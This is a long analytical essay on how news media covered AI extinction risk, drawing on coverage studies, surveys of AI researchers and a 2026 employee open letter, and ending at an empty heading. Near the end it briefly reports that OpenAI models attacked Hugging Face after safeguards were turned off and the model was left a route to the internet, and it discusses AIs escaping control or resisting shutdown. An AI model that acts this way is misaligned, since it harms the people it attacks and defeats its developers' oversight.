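*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (2023), by the Canadian team of Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, reports that Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, or about 5% of the sample. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often than Bengio and three other prominent Canadians in AI. Stephen Hawking was the most-cited critic of AI, but his 71 mentions came from at most about 1% of the articles in the sample.

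These counts measure fame better than they measure opinion. Musk appeared more often than Bengio, so Hawking can be the leading critic only if the researchers did not count Musk as one, despite his warnings. They describe Bengio as an advocate of AI with a stake in its success. That may have been fair for the years they studied, but by the time they published in April 2023, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Assigning him permanently to one side would misclassify much of what he said.

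Academics who appear in the news are not usually the ones their colleagues cite most. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) used Google Scholar to identify the 150 most-cited academics working on AI in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, then searched for their names in 34 British and 80 American news outlets from September 1980 to September 2019. The table shows each group's share of the news mentions and academic citations in its country's sample.

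| Group | Mentions, Britain | Citations, Britain | Mentions, US | Citations, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned in the news | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70.0% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited by academics | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Scholars with industry jobs (20 in Britain, 29 in the US) | 56.6% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 19.3% |

More than half the scholars in each country had no news mentions. After adjusting for citations, field, gender and length of career, the researchers estimated that scholars with industry jobs received about 35 times as many mentions as other scholars in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States. They warn that these multiples are very uncertain. The cause is also unclear, since companies have busy press offices but also hire academics who are already prominent.

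Interviews with 17 British technology journalists help explain why so few people get so much attention. One said that when reporters find a good speaker with "a plausible manner", they may stick with that person for too long. Some admitted reusing quotations from other outlets' articles, so a single interview can produce many mentions. A famous warner and skeptic could therefore appear together in dozens of stories without any editor deciding that the two sides deserved equal space.

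### How often extinction comes up

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the New York Times from January 1986 to mid-2016. They collected more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers per paragraph to rate its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale and mark which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Loss of control came up only 231 times in 30 years, although the share of AI articles that mentioned it had more than tripled since the 1980s.

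The figure of 231 is approximate. The researchers counted a paragraph if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. But the 231 paragraphs may not include every mention of extinction, because the researchers had a separate category for fears that a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, would replace or kill people.

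A more recent study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 168 outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the launch of ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction statement. The language model GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, and it summarized each effect. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, and the model sorted the rest.

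Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles. That is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Stories about extinction itself were presumably even rarer, because the category also includes loss of control that leads to war. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and election manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as bias and invasion of privacy, appeared in 32.9%.

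These percentages depend on how accurately GPT-4o labeled the articles. The two human coders agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the model scored only 0.60 against their labels on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers reported only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases the coders had found. If it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and wrongly included none, their true share of all AI articles would be about 4%. The sample also leaves out many articles behind paywalls, so it may underrepresent newspapers that publish long features on AI.

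*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the other study by the same three researchers, sorted the negative effects reported in 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories. One category, covering the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. It includes problems ranging from a chatbot's weak guardrails to human extinction, so the 20.0% is not the share of articles about extinction.

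Both studies found differences between right- and left-biased outlets. In the 27-country sample, 9.1% of articles in right-biased outlets mentioned existential risks, compared with 6.8% in left-biased ones. In the American articles of the six-country sample, AI safety coverage in right-biased outlets focused on mass harm and extinction, while coverage in left-biased outlets focused on unreliable products. These results are in tension with the complaint of conservative monitors who accused mainstream networks of spreading doom in September 2026. However, the data end almost two years earlier, and an outlet may mention a fear in order to mock it.

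British headlines may have been less divided. In a 2023 study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI, Roe and Perkins found no evidence of strong political polarization, according to Allaham and colleagues. Nielsen quotes early work that described British headlines as alternating between AI's potential to solve social problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". Such headlines balance AI's benefits against its risks. Many warners believe in both, so this balance does not set a warner against a skeptic.

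### What nobody has counted

None of these researchers measured how much space warners received compared with skeptics. Fast and Horvitz coded individual paragraphs, which cannot show whether a story follows a warning near the top with a denial near the end. Allaham and colleagues coded risks without recording who raised them or who disagreed. Brennen and colleagues counted people but did not record their opinions.

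Newer work has not filled the gap. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analyzed 208 articles from a single year of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal to see whether the coverage was hyped or disappointed. That can be judged without recording whether anyone quoted feared extinction. Vicsek et al. found that the three newspapers often presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, a view that both a warner and a skeptic could accept. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that divides AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that AI should advance as fast as possible), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. These categories are closer to the dispute between warners and skeptics, but they describe narratives, and a story with one narrative can still quote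 people who disagree.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have classified the people quoted in stories about AI and human extinction by which side they took. It is therefore unknown whether those stories usually gave warners and skeptics equal weight.

### A study that would measure parity

Researchers could find out by adapting the methods of the climate studies. They would first need a random sample of AI news from 2014 to 2026 to learn how common extinction stories are. They would then need a keyword search, using terms such as "extinction", "existential" and "wipe out humanity", to find enough of these stories to study closely. If only 3% of AI articles mention existential risk, finding 400 by random sampling would mean reading more than 13,000. Researchers could also read a few hundred AI stories that lack the keywords to see how many the search had missed.

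A random sample of 400 extinction stories would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. To compare the years of Musk and Zuckerberg with the period since 2023, researchers would want about 400 stories from each period. They should include paywalled newspapers and broadcast transcripts, and sample from every month so that a burst of coverage like the one in September 2026 doesn't represent the whole year.

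The unit of analysis should be each speaker within each story. Coders would record how many words the story quotes or paraphrases from that person, whether they appear in the headline or opening, and whether they get the last word. Researchers would need to choose their main measure before seeing the results, so they could not pick whichever one supported their suspicions.

Coders should judge a speaker's stance from the story, not from the speaker's reputation. They would record separately whether the speaker considers extinction probable and whether the speaker thinks the risk deserves priority, with a "no clear view" code for each. In the BBC's 2014 report, for example, neither Hawking nor Rollo Carpenter called extinction probable or improbable, so the story would not count as a clash between a warner and a skeptic on that question.

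A separate team should code speakers' expertise from publication records and job histories without seeing the stories, so that no coder rates a speaker as an expert because the speaker was persuasive. The team would distinguish AI safety researchers from other AI researchers, executives and politicians, and note financial interests. The coders who read the stories would also record whether each story tells the audience how expert opinion is divided.

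At least two people should code the same stories independently, and they should report more than the percentage on which they agree. Suppose 90% of speakers have no clear view and 10% take a side. Two coders who assigned these two labels at random, in those proportions, would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

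alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If the coders agreed on 91% of speakers, alpha would be 1 − (0.09 ÷ 0.18), or 0.5, which is poor because researchers usually want at least 0.8. The two coders in the 27-country study reached 0.97, but they were sorting types of risk, which are easier to judge than attitudes. Fast and Horvitz's workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, and guessing would have produced agreement at least half the time.

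A language model could code the remaining stories if researchers first checked its accuracy on warners and skeptics separately. A model that missed skeptics more often than warners would produce an imbalance in the results that did not exist in the news.

### What an industry-led press means for the charge

Equal treatment of warners and skeptics cannot be typical of AI coverage if so little of it mentions extinction. In a hypothetical example, if 3% of AI articles discussed existential risk and half of those paired a warner with a skeptic, the paired stories would make up 1.5% of AI coverage. Critics can still argue that extinction stories were falsely balanced, but their criticism would apply to only a small part of AI news.

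The small share of coverage about extinction may matter more than article counts suggest, because the counts don't measure audience size. One evening newscast can reach far more people than dozens of reports about new gadgets. The counts also stop in October 2024, so they don't cover September 2026, when extinction led the network news.

The counts are more useful for judging the complaint that coverage of extinction crowds out present harms. Allaham and colleagues found that from 2022 to 2024, about seven times as many articles covered societal risks as existential ones, and more than four times as many covered legal and rights-related risks. Dandurand and colleagues argued that coverage of the 2023 open letter overshadowed well-documented problems such as racism and the exploitation of workers, which may be true of the weeks around the letter. The complaint is stronger for the environment,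 which appeared in only 1.86% of the articles on negative effects, about a quarter as many as existential risks.

A reader who considers extinction a top priority will think 3% of AI coverage is far too little, while one who considers the risk negligible may think it is more than enough. Both have reason to worry about the much larger number of stories that start from a company's announcement. A reporter who takes such an announcement at face value gives only one side, and the old habit of looking for a second voice would improve the story.

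## How AI researchers are divided over extinction risk

Critics who say news stories gave warners or skeptics too much space assume that most experts take one side. Surveys of AI researchers support this assumption for some claims but not for others. Few researchers think AI will probably cause human extinction, but in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, more than half put at least a 5% chance on extinction or an equally bad outcome.

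### The 2016 exchange in MIT Technology Review

Researchers were already arguing over survey evidence in September 2016, when the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* in MIT Technology Review. Etzioni complained about alarming headlines in the Guardian and Newsweek. He blamed them on comments by Musk and Hawking, and above all on the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for concern.

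Bostrom's book used surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe sending a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Etzioni objected that one group consisted of participants in a conference in Thessaloniki and another of members of the Greek AI association, and that the book omitted the response rates and the wording of the questions.

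He therefore organized his own poll. In March 2016 the main professional association for AI research, AAAI, sent one anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honored for long and significant contributions. It asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied:

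- None expected it within 10 years.
- 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years.
- 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years.
- 25% said never.

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that for 92.5% of the respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligent AI would arrive, not whether it would threaten humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years", although he took the danger seriously. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the same answers could have produced a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligent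 AI is inevitable.

Bostrom, by contrast, had asked four groups about harm, including the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of the researchers in that group who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's poll cannot show whether experts see a threat. Etzioni's article lists the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI, which contradicts his headline. But the figure Dafoe and Russell took from Bostrom doesn't measure how many experts worry about extinction either. It adds the chance of an existential catastrophe to the chance of an outcome that is bad on balance, so the majority it reports could include researchers who feared only mass unemployment.

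In a response dated November 2, 2016, Etzioni agreed that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not defend using predictions of when superintelligence might arrive to judge whether it is a threat.

Etzioni nevertheless dismissed the worry in the New York Times in 2018 as a fringe argument among AI scientists. But in a larger survey that AI Impacts had conducted in 2016, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. At least half therefore gave that much or more, which is too many to call a fringe. Etzioni was closer to the truth about researchers' priorities, since most respondents did not think the problem was urgent. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, about 63% considered work on AI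 systems with badly chosen goals less valuable than work on other problems in the field, and only about 8% considered it more valuable.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. Of those invited, 2,778 people (15%) took part.

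The researchers asked all respondents about extremely bad outcomes in general, and nearly all also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random.

| Respondents gave the probability of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome (e.g. human extinction), if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
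| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, not that 5% of researchers are worried. The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

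On the general question, 68.3% of respondents still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and about one in ten gave them at least 25%.

About 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had. But when Grace and colleagues asked whether people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, about 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". This may help explain why researchers sounded so dismissive when reporters called them about Musk in July 2017, though a researcher can think Musk misunderstands AI and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

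### How the wording changes the answer

The survey's answers are not entirely consistent. Respondents who were asked how likely AI advances in general were to cause human extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5%, while those asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI gave 10%. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more probable. Naming a particular cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

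The forecasts of when AI would overtake people were even more inconsistent. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

None of the questions was about extinction alone. The direct questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the general one gives extinction only as an example. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability respondents gave. The surveys therefore don't support the claim that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction.

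People may also type "5%" when they mean something much smaller. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. If AI researchers reacted the same way, those giving at least 5% would no longer be a majority.

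Grace doubts that they would. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant tiny fractions of a percent. She knew of only one study that had found the effect, but that study is a good reason to repeat the experiment with AI researchers.

### The 85% who did not reply

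Some AI researchers suspect that the AI Impacts survey attracted people who worry about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their objections to how AI Impacts framed its questions and to its funding. Part of the money came from organizations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI catastrophe.

The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Of the invited researchers, 15% took part, and 57.8% of those gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. This means that about 9% of everyone invited is known to hold that view and about 6% is known not to. Without assumptions about the other 85%, the true share of everyone invited could be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

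However, the share of all invited researchers who hold this view could be very low only if the response bias were very large. If only 20% of them gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, that group would have to be about five and a half times as likely to take part as their colleagues to make up 57.8% of respondents. This seems unlikely, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions on extinction.

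AI Impacts has a stronger argument that alarmed researchers did not skew its results. Researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, for extinction or disempowerment, and they had no strong reason to take part just to raise an alarm. Nonresponse can also lower a survey's estimate of the risk. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond and gave higher estimates.

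### One story, two results

With the 2023 survey, the share measure can be applied to real researchers. Suppose a story gives half its space to a skeptic who says advanced AI will probably turn out well, and half to a warner who says the chance of catastrophe is too large to dismiss. In the table, researchers who reject the skeptic's claim count toward the warner's side, and those who reject the warner's claim count toward the skeptic's.

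| Claim | Researchers who agree | Warner's share of story ÷ share of researchers | Skeptic's share of story ÷ share of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes are more likely than bad ones | 68.3% | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| Extremely bad outcomes have at least a 5% chance | 57.8% | 0.87 | 1.18 |

The story favors the warner if judged by the claim about good outcomes, and the skeptic if judged by the claim about a 5% chance. Both claims rest on the same respondents' answers, so a critic can support either version of the charge by choosing which claim to use. Both imbalances are small compared with the one in the climate example, where a dissenter given half the story had about 17 times the proportionate share.

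A news story that gives equal space to a warner and a skeptic who both hold extreme views overrepresents both. Only about one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, so a warner who calls extinction probable represents at most about a tenth of them but gets half the space. A skeptic who puts the risk at zero represents at most 36%, because 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

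That leaves more than half of the respondents between the two speakers. They think catastrophe is unlikely but possible, and a story that pairs someone who predicts doom with someone who dismisses the risk represents none of them. This is a better criticism of paired stories than either side's complaint that the other got too much space, though it applies only when the speakers are that far apart.

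### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys help explain why researchers disagree, but they are smaller or ask different questions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and received 111 replies (10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for four of these statements.

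| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both. A person can think that a danger deserves attention and also that other people exaggerate it. A reporter could quote such a researcher as either a warner or a skeptic.

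The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Warners argue that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, an idea known as "instrumental convergence". About 63% of all respondents had never heard of the term or knew only the name. Warners can conclude that many skeptics have rejected an argument they do not know.

But skeptics can reply that people learn the vocabulary of a field because they already find its worries convincing. A correlation between familiarity and concern fits both explanations. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning, so each camp could accuse the other of ignorance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of such machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than those who had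 thought less.

Field's safety group was also tiny, probably only seven people, since each of its averages is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them had been part of the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, with which Field was affiliated. The results show that some safety researchers are far more worried than other experts, but not how large the difference is across the field.

A much larger survey seems to contradict the AI Impacts results. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, which was not among the ten most common concerns. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports these findings and answers its own question with "our survey suggests not".

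This goes too far, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and considers a flood of false information almost certain may well name false information as the bigger worry. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan's survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, though Grace was defending her own survey when she made the comparison.

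Still, the 3% figure is the best evidence for critics who say that warners get too much space. If a warner claims that extinction is the most worrying thing about AI, a story that gives the warner half its space overstates support for that claim by a factor of about 17, as in the climate example. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement made the weaker claim that reducing the risk should be a priority, without calling it the highest one.

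The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers about the future of AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. AI Impacts found similar optimism in 2023, and both results are compatible with a small chance of disaster.

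The panel's next round did include a question about disaster, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population, a much lower threshold than extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament also included "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, who gave 9% and 1%. If forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject, experts may be too worried. But a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is limited evidence of skill at predicting events decades away.

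Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, because AI systems that improve their successors could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Their most frequent concerns were that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public view. When a news story pairs a warner with a skeptic, a researcher with these concerns would probably reject the skeptic's complacency without necessarily accepting the warner's prediction.

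### Which experts to count

Critics of climate coverage could measure scientific opinion by asking the people who study the climate, but most AI researchers do not study whether AI will cause human extinction. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

A count of all machine-learning authors includes many people who know how AI systems work but have given the risk little thought. It may also overrepresent optimists, a bias that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of in surveys of AI experts.

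Counting only safety specialists has the opposite problem, because many of them chose the work out of worry. Among people who entered a competition to forecast AI progress in 2025, three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community. In the 2023 survey of authors, 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. A critic who cites the forecasters instead of the surveyed authors can nearly double the share of experts who appear worried.

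Researchers earn citations for contributing to AI, not for judging its dangers well, so relying on the most-cited ones is less of a compromise than it seems. A list of top researchers can also become misleading over time. Geoffrey Hinton was among the fellows who identified themselves as respondents to Etzioni's poll in 2016, and seven years later he was one of the best-known people in the world warning about AI.

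No group is free of these problems, so a survey's result means little unless readers know whom it covers. The broad survey of machine-learning authors is the best single measure of opinion in the field because its researchers did not select people by their views on risk, but it is less useful for judging the risk itself. A reporter could give the results for both machine-learning authors and safety specialists and explain why each group might be wrong.

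### The employees' letter of July 2026

Staff at the leading AI companies know about systems that outsiders have not seen, which is a reason to count them separately. On July 28, 2026, some of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

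*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign for this reason.

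Neither the letter nor the 2023 extinction statement can show a strong consensus, because a list of signatures does not show how many colleagues declined to sign. Tyler Johnston, the founder of an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the letter showed a "strong consensus", but its more than a thousand signatories could be most of the people who build the strongest systems or a small minority of everyone the companies employ.

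Signatories can also influence one another. Lichtenberg describes an "information cascade", in which people stop relying on their own judgment and copy a group that has already taken a public position. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and employees who saw their bosses' names on the list may have signed more readily. But nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, so some evidently thought signing could hurt them. Others may have agreed with the letter and kept quiet for the same reason.

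Self-selection is an even bigger problem with the individual estimates that circulated that autumn. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not coordinate a slowdown. Evan Hubinger put it at more than 10% within a decade. These people chose to speak, and their estimates cover different periods and conditions, so an average would not show what laboratory staff as a whole believe.

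The letter does show that some insiders also worry about where AI is heading. Brooks dismissed Hawking in 2017 because Hawking did not work in AI, but he could no longer make that objection to many of the people giving warnings. Finding out how common the worry is inside the companies would require an anonymous survey of a random sample of their staff, with the response rate published.

### Old answers about weaker systems

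The largest surveys record opinions about AI systems that companies have long since replaced. Respondents to Bostrom's survey answered before modern chatbots existed. Respondents in 2023 had seen GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, and expected AI to need about 22 more years to prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish. AI did so within three years, and in October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts.

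Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. In the 2025 competition that Epoch AI describes, the median forecast for tests of AI research skills was mostly accurate. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that this figure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

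Rapid progress has not necessarily made researchers more worried. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved their forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047, but the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. Seeing AI improve quickly may make people more afraid of it, or more confident that developers can handle it.

A newer wave of the same survey would help to settle this, but in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 survey were still to come. In November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares the answers of 241 language models with those of AI researchers, still took the researchers' answers from the 2023 survey. The best-known survey of expert opinion was therefore almost three years old when extinction led the evening news in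 September 2026.

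## How much weight reporters owe each side

A reporter who knows how AI researchers are divided over extinction still has to decide how much weight to give a warner and a skeptic. The reporter could give them equal space, or give each side space in proportion to the number of experts who agree with it. They could also explain how good each side's evidence is, or give a warning extra weight because so much is at stake if it is true. A story that quotes both sides can meet one of these standards and fail another, so critics who call it falsely balanced need to say which standard they mean.

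### Equal room

The simplest version of the balance norm is to give each side equal space, which reporters can do on deadline without understanding the subject. Terzian, in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, calls balanced coverage a cornerstone of informative journalism, but notes that scholars often criticize it for turning into false balance. Professional guidance is looser than an equal-space rule. The Online News Association's *Balance and fairness* describes balanced stories as ones that attempt "to present all sides of a story".

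Giving every side equal room is a problem because each side's share then depends on how many sides the reporter finds. When Improve the News covered the 2023 extinction statement as three narratives, the warning got about a third of the words. With two narratives it would have got half, on the same evidence. Anyone who disagrees can also get a full share, however bad their reasons.

### Room in proportion to expert numbers

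Under this standard, each side's share depends on which claim the reporter chooses. A reporter who used the 2023 survey of AI researchers to divide 400 words would give the warner 231 if the question were whether extremely bad outcomes have at least a 5% chance, but only 127 if it were whether good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. Readers wouldn't learn how researchers divide from either article, because they don't count words.

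The number of experts on each side is also only a rough guide to who is right, and this standard puts new warnings at the greatest disadvantage. If reporters gave a warning little space until many experts accepted it, the public would get a full account of it only long after the people who study it knew about it.

### The strength of the evidence

*How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (Gerken, 2019) starts from two rules for science reporters. Balanced Reporting requires them to present opposing hypotheses without favoring any. Reliable Reporting requires them to present the most reliably based hypotheses and leave out those that lack a reliable basis. The rules conflict whenever one side has much better evidence. The BBC's guidelines contain a version of this conflict, since they call for "due impartiality" on controversial subjects but also allow reporters to give minority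 views less weight than the prevailing consensus.

Some critics of false balance would drop the first rule. Gerken, a philosopher at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks both rules need changing. Reliable Reporting is too strict because scientists take many hypotheses seriously before they have good evidence for them. For example, medical researchers may check a drug for a side effect they have no particular reason to expect. If reporters could mention only reliably based claims about extinction, they would have to leave out both the warner who predicts it and the skeptic who rules it out.

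Gerken proposes replacing Balanced Reporting with a norm that reporters who present opposing hypotheses should, whenever feasible, reflect the "nature and strength" of the scientific justification for each. He thinks this is usually possible because scientific justification comes in degrees and scientists can put it into words. One of his examples is a CNN story about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism. CNN reported that scientists rejected the claim of a link and also explained why it was wrong. The story quoted an expert discussing 17 earlier studies in seven countries, and explained that Andrew Wakefield, who had reported a link in 1998, had altered or misrepresented information about the 12 children he studied.

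This differs from telling readers how many experts agree, though much of what researchers call weight-of-evidence reporting does only that. Gerken cites Dunwoody and Kohl, two researchers who prefer the name "weight of experts". The difference hardly matters for vaccines, because the experts agree on the basis of those studies, but it matters a great deal for extinction, because many of the researchers who answered the surveys had not studied the risk.

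A reporter who followed Gerken's rule in September 2026 would have spent less time on Evan Hubinger's 10% and more on the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face that July. According to Ball, television interviewers mostly missed the chance to do this. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the attack, and Ball thinks the interviewer should then have asked whether he had anything else. Ball also reports that Melanie Mitchell, the skeptic in the 2023 Munk Debate, said OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that its staff could have switched the model off if they had been paying attention. The attack is evidence that a model can do damage its developers did not want, but it is much weaker evidence that a future model could resist being switched off.

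Gerken admits that reporters sometimes lack the expertise or space to follow his rule. The rule also covers only part of the dispute about extinction. He wrote it for hypotheses about the world, such as the claim that a vaccine causes autism, and he set aside the role of values in science. Evidence bears on whether AI systems could escape human control, but people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether that danger should be a global priority.

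### The argument from high stakes

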